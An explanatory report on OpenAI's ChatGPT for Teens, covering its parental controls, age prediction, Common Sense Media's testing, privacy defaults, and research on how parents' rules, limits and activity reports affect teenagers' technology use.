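OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It adds settings, instructions and filters to ordinary ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), these apply automatically if the user gives an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18. Parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, are an optional addition.

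| Safeguard or setting | Teen account without a linked parent | Teen account with a linked parent |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18 rules on self-harm, violence, sexual content and romantic language | On | On |
| "Reduce sensitive content" filter | On, and the teen can't turn it off | On, but the parent may be able to turn it off |
| Safety alerts to a parent | None | On |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Off unless the teen sets them | Off unless the parent sets them |
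| Study hours, when new chats start in tutoring mode | Off unless the teen sets them | Off unless the parent sets them |
| Use of chats to improve OpenAI's models | On unless the teen turns it off | On unless the parent turns it off |

Suppose Lena's father wants to link his account to hers. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, he sends an invitation to her phone or email address and she accepts it, or she invites him. He can link to several teens, but Lena can link to only one parent, which is awkward if her parents live apart. He then controls eleven settings, including voice, image generation and memory (whether ChatGPT draws on what it has saved about her). He can't read her conversations. The alerts start automatically, but most of the other settings stay as they were until he changes them.

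Lena can't change the settings he manages, but she can unlink the accounts whenever she likes. OpenAI then notifies him, he loses control of the settings, and the alerts stop. Teens can also end Instagram's supervision, and Meta tells the parent immediately.

Letting teens unlink makes linking easier to accept, and a teen who couldn't unlink could open another account. But a teen who is about to confide something serious can also unlink first, which removes the alerts. Notifying the parent of the unlinking then matters a great deal, because the notice may be the only sign that something has changed.

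A safeguard that needs a linked account can help only the families that link one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 teens go through a crisis that shows in their chats, 10% of them have linked accounts, and alerts catch 80% of crises on linked accounts. Then 100 teens have a parent who could receive an alert, and 80 of those parents get one, so alerts reach a parent in 8% of the crises (0.10 × 0.80). Perfect alerts would raise that only to 10%, while doubling the number of linked families would raise it to 16%.

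The example assumes that crises are as common in linked families as in others. They may well be rarer in linked families, because linking takes a parent who makes the effort and a teen who agrees. If only 5% of teens in crisis had linked accounts, 4% of crises would reach a parent.

By contrast, a default protection that worked only half the time would reach 500 of the 1,000 teens. It wouldn't do the same job, because a reply that gives Lena a crisis line doesn't bring her father upstairs. Still, the comparison suggests fixing what the chatbot does for every teen before refining what it does for a tenth of them.

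### How Common Sense Media tested it

The most detailed outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Its staff tested ChatGPT from 13 July to 17 August, before the launch, and ran the same prompts again from 25 August to 28 September on accounts they had confirmed were in the new teen mode. The two rounds totaled more than 4,000 prompts, split about evenly.

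The first round of testing used paid accounts, some registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others to 17-year-olds without one. The second added free accounts, other ages from 13 to 17, and several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Testers mostly left the settings on their defaults, as a busy family would. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided which of 390 mental-health prompts called for a referral to help. A panel of clinicians scored the replies. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

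The institute ran the two rounds one after the other, so it can't separate the effects of teen mode from any change in the underlying model between July and September. Testing accounts with and without teen mode in the same week would have been cleaner, but only OpenAI could easily arrange that. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. The testers didn't try voice, image generation or group chats, and the institute didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another. The testers also followed scripts, and a scripted 13-year-old may differ from a real one in ways that affect software trained on real behaviour.

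OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors, and the institute made corrections. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the company still disputed the findings after publication and defended its process for linking accounts. Common Sense Media both tests children's media and campaigns on it, so its overall rating deserves more caution than its counts of what the chatbot did.

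### How a product decides who is a minor

Default protections for minors depend on the company knowing which users are minors. If Lena signs up as a 19-year-old, she gets none of the safeguards in the table above until OpenAI works out that she is lying. Companies have a few ways of establishing age, and each fails in a different way.

| Method | What it relies on | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
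| Stated date of birth | Honesty at sign-up | Misses any minor who types an earlier year |
| Age prediction | Patterns in how someone uses the account | Misses some minors and flags some adults |
| Selfie or identity document | A photograph or an official record | Selfies are least reliable near 18; some adults have no document or won't share one |
| Child flag on the device | A parent marking the device as a child's | Misses minors whose parents don't set it or who use another device |

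ChatGPT combines the first three of these methods. It asks for an age at sign-up, and since January 2026 it has also used software to estimate whether a user is under 18 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate is based on the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they're active, how they use the account and how long the account has existed. OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions aren't perfect.

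If the software places an adult in teen mode, they can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age.

Common Sense Media's testers tried to get ChatGPT's age prediction to move the accounts registered to 19-year-olds into teen mode. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them places, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved an account to teen mode, even though some of its replies correctly gave the user's age as 13. A parent who reads such a reply could easily assume that the teen protections are on.

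A week may be too short to test software that weighs an account's history, so the result can't show how often real teens go undetected. It does show that a plain statement of age wasn't enough, which is hard to defend because that is about the clearest evidence a user can offer.

The only available error rate for OpenAI's age-prediction system comes from a Wall Street Journal report early in 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, the system had misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same rate. If it applied to all 100 million, about 12 million minors would have adult accounts. The real number should be lower, because teens who give their true age go into teen mode whatever the software predicts.

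Adults wrongly flagged as minors also add up quickly, because adults are the large majority of users. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Suppose 100 million are minors and 900 million are adults, and the software catches 88% of the minors and wrongly flags 3% of the adults, a figure invented for the example. Teen mode would then hold 88 million minors and 27 million adults, so nearly a quarter of the people in it would be adults. The company could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but every extra percentage point of adults wrongly flagged is another 9 million people.

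### What a wrong guess costs

An adult mistakenly placed in teen mode loses some content and features until they prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who were annoyed by this and worried that verification would compromise their privacy. This is a real drawback, particularly for people who have good reasons to keep a chatbot account separate from their legal identity, but most can regain access by taking a selfie.

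A teen with an adult account loses the under-18 rules and the possibility of a linked parent. A family that has done everything right can lose these protections too. If ChatGPT classifies a linked teen as having turned 18, it notifies the teen and the parent, ends the link and stops the alerts. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* tells a teen who is still under 18 to check the account's age category and verify it if that option is available, but a 14-year-old may have no identity document to show. Turning the sensitive-content filter back on restores only part of the protection.

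An adult wrongly placed in teen mode has reason to complain, but a 15-year-old with an adult account usually doesn't. A company that tunes its software by the complaints it receives will therefore drift towards letting more minors through. The only protection against that drift is to deliberately measure how many minors the software misses, using accounts whose owners' ages the company knows, and ideally to publish the result.

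Common Sense Media proposes instead that OpenAI treat everyone as a minor by default until it has verified that they are an adult. Teens would then gain nothing by giving a false birth date. But hundreds of millions of adults would have to show their face or an identity document to use the ordinary product.

### Privacy defaults

OpenAI's defaults restrict what teens see much more than what the company collects from them. Common Sense Media's testers found memory, personalised marketing, marketing measurement and personalised ads switched on when they created teen accounts. OpenAI also uses teens' chats to train its models unless the teen or a linked parent opts out, the same default as for adults. Deleting data keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models already trained.

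Despite these settings, OpenAI states in its help pages that it shows no advertisements to accounts it predicts belong to minors. Testers saw none on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, although they did see product recommendations with photographs, prices and links to buy. The institute objects that the promise appears in help articles but not in the company's binding legal documents. Its privacy reviewers read more than 31 OpenAI policies and found no clear disclosure or commitment on over a third of their criteria.

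OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but sign-up doesn't check for it, so a 13-year-old can agree to all of this alone. Privacy problems are also the hardest for a family to notice. Lena's father might see that she is on her phone at midnight, but he would see no sign at home that her chats had become training data.

OpenAI could easily turn off training on teens' chats, in the same way that it already locks the sensitive-content filter on for them. It would lose some data, but teens' conversations would be no worse. A new California law will require several of these settings to be off for teens in the state.

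### Equipping parents or holding the company responsible

People who accept these facts still disagree about who should act on them. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that parents should. Families differ in what they think a child is ready for, and parental controls can fit those differences better than a ban or a single age limit. Ambrose wants companies to make the controls easy to find and understand. She also wants phones and computers to offer a child flag, which a parent sets once and which tells apps and websites that the user is underage. Companies would then not need to check every adult's age, which she opposes because it makes them collect more personal information.

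Child-safety groups reply that most parents won't take part. Torney and Radesky argue that parental controls "don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them". Torney called the controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's 2025 announcement, *Introducing parental controls*, but he objects to relying on them. The experts interviewed in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) want the company to prove first that it can be trusted. Common Sense Media goes furthest and wants OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work.

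OpenAI's answer to that demand is that teens without a safe version would turn to less safe models, as Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, argued in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*. She also accepted that such tools need to be safe by default, so the company and its critics disagree more about whether the product meets that standard than about the standard itself. Her prediction is plausible, since teens have many chatbots to choose from, but it also serves OpenAI's interests, and she offered no evidence for it.

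The take-up figures support the child-safety groups' position on anything that could cause serious harm. The device flag would improve on linking app by app, but it is optional, and if parents used it as often as they now use controls on phones, about half of families would have it. ITIF itself recommends addressing conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts, which is hard to leave to parental settings. But ITIF is right that some settings have no correct value for every family. Parents can reasonably decide whether a 16-year-old may generate images or use voice at ten in the evening, and a company that decides for everyone will be wrong for many families.

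A default that only a parent can loosen suits much of what lies between these cases. Instagram's content setting for teens works this way, and AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* describes a plan to extend the approach to time limits and overnight blocks. The protection stays in place if a parent does nothing, and a teen who wants more freedom has a reason to involve a parent. That teen also has a stronger reason to sign up as an adult, so strict defaults will protect few of the teens who most want to escape them unless the company gets better at detecting false ages.

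## Setting limits on time and features

Even if a company locks a default limit on ChatGPT, Lena can unlink her account or switch to another chatbot, so the limit works well only if she mostly goes along with it. Across many studies, parents' rules have almost no relation to compulsive use on average, but the results differ widely between families. Parents' mediation style may explain some of that difference.

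### Why the same rule meets acceptance or resistance

According to Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory, people follow a rule more reliably when they have made its purpose their own than when they only fear the penalty. Parents can encourage this with an autonomy-supportive style, giving reasons for rules and taking the child's view seriously. Controlling parents rely on threats, anger or guilt. Inconsistent parents forbid something one day and allow it the next.

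Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that someone has threatened. A teenager who feels it may do the forbidden thing or want it more. Media rules provoke it easily because children increasingly see their media use as their own business as they get older. Inconsistent rules cause a different problem, because a parent who gives in ends the argument but teaches the child that arguing works.

For *A matter of style*, Fikkers, Piotrowski and Valkenburg tested these ideas by surveying 1,029 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 14 in autumn 2012 and again a year later. The adolescents rated how their parents would forbid, for example, a violent film. The parents might explain why it was better not to watch, get angry if the child still wanted to, or say no when the child knew the ban would soon lapse. The table shows how strongly each style was associated with violent media use and aggression in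 the first survey.

| Style of restriction | Correlation with hours of violent media | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-supportive | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Controlling | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Inconsistent | 0.26 | 0.22 |

These correlations are several times larger than the pooled average for restriction, and those for the supportive and inconsistent styles fit the theory. Reactance would predict that children of controlling parents watch more violent media, but the controlling style was not associated with more of this viewing. The researchers suggest that some controlling parents are so strict that their children get no chance to rebel.

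A year later, however, no style predicted a change in violent viewing or, through it, in aggression. The researchers think a year may be too long because families constantly renegotiate rules at this age. It is also possible that, as with warmth, parents find it easier to explain a rule calmly and stick to it when the child isn't very interested in violent games. The style of parents' talk about violence made no difference in either survey.

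*The Impacts of Motivational Framing of Technology Restrictions on Adolescent Concealment* (Weinstein and Przybylski, 2019) avoids this problem by reporting an experiment with 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds. Each read one of four randomly assigned versions of a story in which a mother restricts a 15-year-old's use of a new phone app. She threatens punishment, uses guilt, offers understanding and a reason, or simply imposes the restriction. Readers of the understanding version expected to hide their app use slightly less than readers of the restriction-only version, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Threats and guilt slightly increased the wish to resist but did not clearly increase expected hiding.

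The experiment is good evidence that the way a parent sets a rule affects a teenager's first reaction to it. But the effects were small, the teenagers were imagining someone else's mother, and what they expected to do may differ from what they would do at home. Teenagers who described their own mothers as supportive of their autonomy expected to hide less, whichever version they read.

Two other studies suggest that strict rules need not feel controlling. *Predicting Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use From Profiles of Internet-Specific Parenting Practices* compares adolescents with many rules and frequent interruptions from their parents. Those whose parents were also warm and granted them autonomy had fewer symptoms of problematic use, both at the time and later, than those whose parents were not warm and did not grant autonomy. The Digital Wellness Lab's *School Phone Restrictions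 and Student Psychological Needs* (2026) asked students about their schools' phone policies. Students whose schools banned phones from the premises were more positive about the policy's effect on their autonomy than those whose schools banned them only during the school day. Students who thought their school had explained its goals clearly were also more positive, but students who like a policy may remember the explanation as clearer, so this is weak evidence that explaining helps.

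### Rules set in advance and rules set in the moment

Parents can set rules in advance about when, where and for how long a child uses social media, such as keeping the phone downstairs at night. They can also impose reactive restrictions, which are limits set in the moment, such as shouting upstairs at midnight to put the phone away. In *Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use*, Vossen, van den Eijnden and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 studies and found that rules set in advance were associated with fewer symptoms of compulsive use, while reactive restrictions were associated with more. In one of the studies, the correlations were −0.25 for rules and 0.23 for reactive restrictions.

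This contrast comes from only two studies, both by members of the team that wrote the review, and a third study found no relation for rules. Some questionnaires also count conflict with parents over social media as a symptom. A parent who often orders a teenager off the phone will cause such conflicts, and this could account for part of the correlation with reactive restrictions.

Adolescents' symptoms may also rise before parents change their limits. Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices*, surveyed 1,928 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 16 up to three times, a year apart, and compared each one with their own usual level. When an adolescent's symptoms rose, the parents interrupted more and set fewer rules a year later. Changes in either kind of limit did not predict changes in symptoms. Parents seem to drop rules that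 aren't working and interrupt instead. Only 712 adolescents were still in the study by the third survey, mainly because whole schools or classes dropped out.

Rules that can't cure a problem might still prevent it. Geurts, Koning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media Use*, surveying 315 Dutch adolescents four times between 2020 and 2022. At the start, all of them had at most one of nine addiction symptoms. The rules covered, for example, going online in the hour before sleep and taking a phone to bed. About a third of those with later data went on to report two or more symptoms.

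Across the whole group, strict rules made no difference to whether adolescents developed symptoms, but the results varied with age. Below about 12.3 years, adolescents with stricter rules were less likely to develop symptoms, and above about 15.7 they were more likely to. Between those ages there was no clear relation.

If one in three adolescents would ordinarily develop symptoms, rules one standard deviation stricter would be associated with a risk of about 22 in 100 at age 12.3 and about 48 in 100 at age 15.7. The true effect at either age could be much larger or close to zero.

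The researchers also expected rules to work better if the child helped set them, but found no sign of this. They found no sign either that the rules' effect depended on how warm the parents were, how often they looked at their own phones during conversations, or how well they agreed with each other. These results don't refute self-determination theory. The study was large enough to detect a medium effect but had only about a one in five chance of detecting a small one. It also measured the child's part in setting rules with a single question to the parents, who may overestimate how much they listen.

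Together, these studies support explaining limits and setting them early, but they suggest that the benefit of either is small. Designers also have other grounds for doing both, since a reason is easy to display and a limit known in advance causes fewer arguments.

### Limits that governments set

Governments have also limited minors' screen time, which spares parents from enforcing a rule. From 2011 until the start of 2022, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. In a 2017 evaluation, Lee, Kim and Hong estimated that the ban lengthened sleep by only about a minute and a half a night. The ban did not cover phone games, so young players could easily switch to them.

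In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online play on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. But their records didn't identify minors, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. The study also doesn't cover the much tighter 2021 rule, which allows an hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

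Britain tested limits at home before deciding on a national policy. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), which the government commissioned, describes pilots in which families with teens aged 13 to 17 spent May 2026 under one of three restrictions on apps such as Snapchat, TikTok and Instagram. Some teens had 15 minutes a day for each app, others had no access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and others deleted the apps. A control group changed nothing.

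Families found the overnight curfew easiest to enforce and reported better sleep most consistently under it, and many kept it after the study. Teens broke the 15-minute cap most often, partly because it interrupted their conversations and led to new negotiations several times a day. Deleting the apps improved concentration most clearly, but it also cut teens off from friends, and few families wanted to continue. Under all three limits, teens spent much of the time saved on other screens.

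Savanta also found that parents' consistency predicted success better than their motivation did. Exceptions for a sleepover or a trip did no harm when they had a clear end, but the limit tended to collapse when parents made exceptions ad hoc or forgot to switch it back on. Teens minded a restriction less if it applied to everyone. Parents could also blame the study for the rule, which made arguments less personal.

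These findings come from interviews with paid volunteers who partly chose their own restriction, and nobody checked their phone use. They are therefore better evidence of which limits families can tolerate than of which limits improve teenagers' health. For a chatbot, they support one automatic overnight limit rather than a daily allowance of minutes. They also support having the company set that limit for all teens, so that Lena's father doesn't have to be the only parent in her class who sets one.

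### Quiet hours, break reminders and feature switches

ChatGPT's optional Quiet Hours work like the British curfew. When Common Sense Media's testers turned them on from a parent's account, ChatGPT shut for the chosen period and displayed a message saying that the parent had set Quiet Hours. The testers could not open a chat in the ordinary way, but they found a workaround. Only OpenAI can fix this, since most parents would never think to look for it.

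Even a limit that nobody can get round closes only one app. In a randomised trial in Chile, giving parents control software did not reduce children's internet use. Quiet Hours are probably more useful as the written form of something a family has already agreed than as a substitute for agreeing it. (Study Hours, which a parent can also schedule, change how ChatGPT answers but leave it open.)

Break reminders work without a parent's involvement, and OpenAI tells new teen users that they support wellbeing. Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both appeared in single conversations of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. None appeared in three-hour sessions in which testers sent close to 400 prompts across several chats. The reminders therefore seem to depend on the length of one chat rather than the total time a teen has spent in the app.

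Lena starts one chat for the Treaty of Versailles, another for her cousin's birthday and a third when she can't sleep, so she might never see a reminder if each chat is timed separately. Counting time across chats would fix this. A randomised trial on teen accounts could test whether teens would then stop chatting.

Feature switches, such as those that let a parent with a linked account turn off voice, memory and images, limit what a chatbot can do rather than when a child can use it. The institute did not test whether these switches work.

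No study of mediation covers such switches either, so the case for each one rests on judgement. Memory lets a tutor track which equations a student keeps getting wrong. It also lets a chatbot resume a late-night talk about loneliness, which may strengthen the child's attachment to it. Voice helps a child who reads slowly, but it also makes a chatbot sound more like a person. A single switch can't separate these uses, so parents would have an easier choice if a company offered memory for schoolwork but not for personal conversations. Vossen and colleagues found that rules about online content were generally unrelated to compulsive use, so parents have more reason to turn off a feature to avoid a specific risk than to reduce the child's use of the chatbot.

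Timing probably matters as much here as with bedtimes. When a teen starts using ChatGPT for Teens, pop-ups invite her to choose a voice and to "create images worth sharing". Reactance theory predicts the most resistance when a parent takes away something a teen has already enjoyed, as a father would if he switched off voice and images a month later. The teens and parents in Savanta's interviews thought that limits introduced early and gradually would be easier to accept than limits on established habits. OpenAI could ask parent and teen to go through the switches together when they link their accounts.

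### A ten o'clock cut-off, written three ways

If Lena's father wants the chatbot to close at 10 p.m. on school nights, the designer decides what Lena sees at 10, whether she can ask for more time, and what happens the next night. The table shows three versions of this cut-off.

| | Controlling | Inconsistent | Autonomy-supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lena reads at 10 p.m. | "Your father has locked this app. We will tell him if you try to get round it." | "Time's up! Tap here to keep going." | "Closed until 7, so that you can sleep. Your dad's reason: you were exhausted last term. Need longer tonight? Ask him." |
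| She wants 20 more minutes before Friday's test | She has no way to ask | She taps, and nobody answers for the extra time | Her request and her reason go to her father, who can allow 20 minutes or say why not |
| The next night | The app locks, and he threatens to take her phone | The limit is still off, because he forgot to restore it | The app closes at ten again without anyone doing anything |

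The autonomy-supportive version is as strict as the controlling one. The app closes at the same time every night, and Lena's father can refuse the extra 20 minutes. But in the autonomy-supportive version, Lena knows the reason and has a legitimate way to object. The understanding mother in the British experiment also restricted the app.

Companies are more likely to build the inconsistent version by accident than any other, because a button to keep going looks friendly and keeps people in the app. Inconsistent restriction also had the worst record in the Dutch survey, where it was associated with more viewing of violent content and more aggression. The limit's automatic return to ten o'clock matters most on the night after an exception, when a tired parent is least likely to remember the setting.

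A warning at 9:45 would also help. If the chatbot closes mid-explanation, even a limit the family set weeks ago will feel like an interruption, much as the 15-minute cap did in the British pilots. The closing screen should also show a crisis line, because a 14-year-old who opens the app at eleven may be looking for help and needs to see where else to find it.

No one has compared these three versions in a real chatbot. The best available estimate of the effect of wording alone is a quarter of a point, from Weinstein and Przybylski's experiment. Fixing the exception and the next night may matter more, but the evidence for that comes from surveys and interviews.

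### Loosening limits from primary school to 17

Limits should loosen as children grow up, because older teenagers need practice managing themselves and strict rules seem to stop working. A reasonable schedule for a chatbot might look like this.

| Age | Time | Features | Evidence on strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school, to about 12 | A parent sets the hours, and the chatbot is closed overnight | A parent turns each one on | Fewer children developed compulsive social media use |
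| 13 to 15 | Closed overnight by default, with parent and teen choosing the hour together | Parent and teen review them when linking accounts | No clear effect either way |
| 16 and 17 | The teen sets the hours, starting from a suggested bedtime | The teen decides, except where a feature carries a serious risk | More teens developed compulsive social media use |

The evidence for the general direction is moderate. One meta-analysis supports it: restriction was associated with less problematic media use among children but not among adolescents. In the 88-study pool, however, age made no difference. The theory also predicts this direction, since the wish for independence grows through the teens. Families in the British pilots thought a 9 p.m. curfew suited younger teens better than older ones.

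The evidence for the exact ages is weak. The turning points of 12.3 and 15.7 come from 315 adolescents in one country during the pandemic, and nearly four in ten had no later data. Parents' rules also relaxed steeply with age in that sample, so a 16-year-old with strict rules was unusual. Parents who stayed strict may have been responding to other trouble they saw coming. A designer should treat 16 as a sensible age to hand over control and be ready to change it.

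The most encouraging result for strict limits applies to children who are too young to use the main chatbots under the companies' own rules. Tutors for primary schools do serve these children, so their makers have the best case for firm limits set by adults.

Common Sense Media ran the same tests on ChatGPT accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old and detected no difference in language, complexity or the topics the chatbot would discuss. Families therefore have to remember to loosen the limits themselves as a teen gets older. A company could prompt parent and teen to review the hours on each birthday, so that a bedtime set at 13 does not still apply at 17 only because they forgot to change it.

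## Choosing what parents can see

A parent can set a chatbot to close at ten each night without seeing any of the child's conversations. A company that builds for minors has to decide how much parents should see. The usual tool is an activity report, a regular account of what a child does in the product. (Safety alerts, which go out only when a conversation suggests serious danger, raise separate problems.) A more detailed report makes parents more likely to spot trouble, but it also gives the child a reason to tell the chatbot less.

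### From time totals to transcripts

Activity reports come in four levels of detail. A time total gives the minutes a child spent in the app. A topic list names the subjects the child raised, a summary describes the conversations in a few sentences, and a transcript reproduces every message.

| Product | What it shows a parent |
|---|---|
| Gemini, through Google's Family Link | An on/off switch for access |
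| Character.AI | Minutes of use and, in some versions, the characters the teen used most |
| Meta AI | Up to ten topics from the past seven days |
| ChatGPT with a linked account | Settings and safety alerts, but no conversations |
| Khanmigo | The child's full chat history |

*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes most companies' controls as coarse because they determine only whether, when and where a child can use AI. Its example from Google is the Family Link switch in the table.

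Character.AI's first report for parents, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025), was a weekly email with the teen's average daily minutes, favourite characters and time spent with each. The character names can help parents tell an hour with a history teacher from an hour with a romantic companion. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, so the reports now cover mainly videos, stories and streams. A help text republished by k-ID, an age-verification company, describes only daily totals and a weekly digest of screen time, and parents can't set a limit.

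Meta shows parents the topics of a teen's conversations with Meta AI, but not the messages or replies. In April 2026, it gave parents who supervise a teen on Instagram, Facebook or Messenger a tab listing these topics (Meta, 2026, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*). It extended this to the separate Meta AI app on 5 October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

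Such a list is easy to misread. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* lists 16 headings, such as Academics, Relationships, and Health and Well-being. When a teen asks about one sub-topic, parents see the heading and all its possible sub-topics, so if Lena asks about a sore knee, her father may see "substance use and recovery" on the screen. The help page explains this, but many parents will open the list without reading that page.

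Neither Meta nor Character.AI offers summaries. Parents often get transcripts without any company's help, either by sharing an account, as the families in Zhang and colleagues' interviews did, or by looking at their child's phone. In the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues studied, parents mostly supervised by reading chat logs, and one parent knew that their daughter was deleting hers.

### What a weekly message changed in Chile

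A randomised trial gives the best evidence that reports can change behaviour at home. In *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use*, Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2020) worked with 7,707 Chilean parents of children in grades 7 and 8. The children had good marks, came from poor families, and had received a free computer and a year of free internet from the government. One company supplied all the connections, so the researchers knew how much data each household used every day. At the start, this was equivalent to roughly three hours online a day.

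For 14 weeks from December 2013, every parent received a weekly text message expressing hope that the child was making good use of the computer. The control group received nothing else. A second group also learned how many megabytes the child had downloaded in a recent week, and whether a typical child had downloaded more, less or about the same. A third group was offered help installing parental control software, and a fourth got both the download information and the offer. Within each group, half the parents got their message on the same weekday every week and the other half on a random day.

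Households that received only the figures used 6% to 10% less data than the control group. Across both groups that received figures, use fell by 7%, or about seven minutes a day. The reduction lasted through the 12 weeks after the messages stopped. Offering help with the software had no significant effect. Only about 15% of parents accepted the offer, and use didn't fall in the days after they installed the software.

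Receiving a message had an effect apart from the figures in it. Households that got messages on random days used 10 to 15 megabytes a day less than those that got them on a fixed day, a difference about as large as the effect of the figures. Even the bare reminder reduced use the next day during the first half of the trial. The researchers think people stop noticing predictable messages, though they also suggest that parents may have taken unscheduled ones as a personal reproach.

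Meta's topic list gives parents no such nudge because they have to open it to see it. Character.AI's weekly email does, but parents may soon skim past it if it always comes on the same day. A company could easily test sending the email at irregular times.

The effect varied widely between families. Giving parents the figures cut use by about 26 megabytes a day in single-parent homes and 4 in others, and cut it more where parents were closely involved in the child's schooling. Use fell most among children whose data showed heavy use but whose parents had not thought they were online too much. Children who played computer games daily cut back a lot. Those who used the computer daily for homework showed no significant change, which is mildly reassuring for makers of AI tutors.

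The figures also more than doubled the share of parents who talked about the messages with their children, from about 20% in the control group. Slightly more parents punished their children over computer use (about 8.5%, against 7% in the control group), and more also reported calm discussions. When the first message described a child's use as typical or low, use rose over the next few days. A chatbot company that compares Lena with the average teen could therefore encourage more use in half its families.

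The trial measured data use, so it can't show what the children gave up or whether they were better off. It also didn't measure whether they hid more from their parents. It supports showing parents time totals to reduce use, but it provides little evidence about the more revealing reports.

### How parents come to know things

Researchers had long found that teenagers whose parents know where they are and whom they are with get into less trouble. They called this knowledge "monitoring" and advised parents to do more of it. Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr pointed out in *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (2000) that the questionnaires used in this research measured how much parents knew but not how they had found out.

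Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, and distinguished three ways parents might learn about their children's lives. Teenagers might volunteer information, parents might ask them or their friends, or parents might insist on knowing, for example by requiring an account of every evening out. What teenagers volunteered was most closely related to what parents knew. Kerr, Stattin and Burk (2010) later followed 938 adolescents for two years and found that what teenagers volunteered predicted how much their parents knew later, while parents' questions and rules did not.

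Other researchers objected that this gave parents too little credit. Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler (2004) analysed American data and concluded that parental control adds to parents' knowledge and is associated with less delinquency. Laird, Marrero and Sentse (2010) found that parents' questions were associated with less antisocial behaviour among adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised. Disclosure also depends partly on parents, because teenagers tell more to parents who listen well. Delinquency in turn reduces disclosure, since a teenager who has been shoplifting has less they want to tell their parents.

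Lena's father could learn things from a chatbot transcript that he wouldn't learn by questioning her. The Swedish parents had no such record of their child's private conversations, so chatbot surveillance could still inform parents despite Stattin and Kerr's finding. But the finding shows how much parents could lose if surveillance makes a teenager stop volunteering information, because a transcript doesn't cover what happens at school or at a party.

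Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013) followed 497 Dutch families from when the adolescents were about 13. Adolescents who felt their parents invaded their privacy tended to become more secretive, and their parents later knew less about them. Some of these parents may have been snooping because they already sensed something was wrong.

Monitoring apps, which let parents track or restrict a child's phone, are a closer parallel to a chatbot's activity report. In *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues analyzed 736 reviews by children and teens of 37 such apps. Of these reviews, 76% gave one star. The reviewers called the apps too restrictive and invasive, and said the apps had damaged their relationships with their parents. Annoyed users are the most likely to write reviews, so the percentage overstates how many young users dislike the apps, but the complaints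 still show what some of them object to.

In *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018), much of the same team surveyed 215 parents and their teens. Parents who allowed their teens little autonomy were the most likely to use monitoring apps, and monitored teens had encountered more online risks than unmonitored teens. The apps may not have helped, or parents may have installed them after something went wrong. The second explanation has some support, since teens who had been victimised online were more likely to be monitored.

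Most of these apps restricted the phone as well as reporting on it, and most teens had little say in their use. A report that Lena has agreed to and can read herself might provoke much less resentment, but no study has compared these two kinds of monitoring for a chatbot.

### What parents notice, and what they ask for

Berkane and colleagues' analysis of 1,628 Reddit posts suggests that parents would miss important things even with full access. Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI companions in 27% of their posts, and parents in 5%. Parents raised sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk in 47% of their posts, and teenagers in 6%. The rates were much closer for attachment and dependence, at 16% of parents' posts and 19% of teenagers'.

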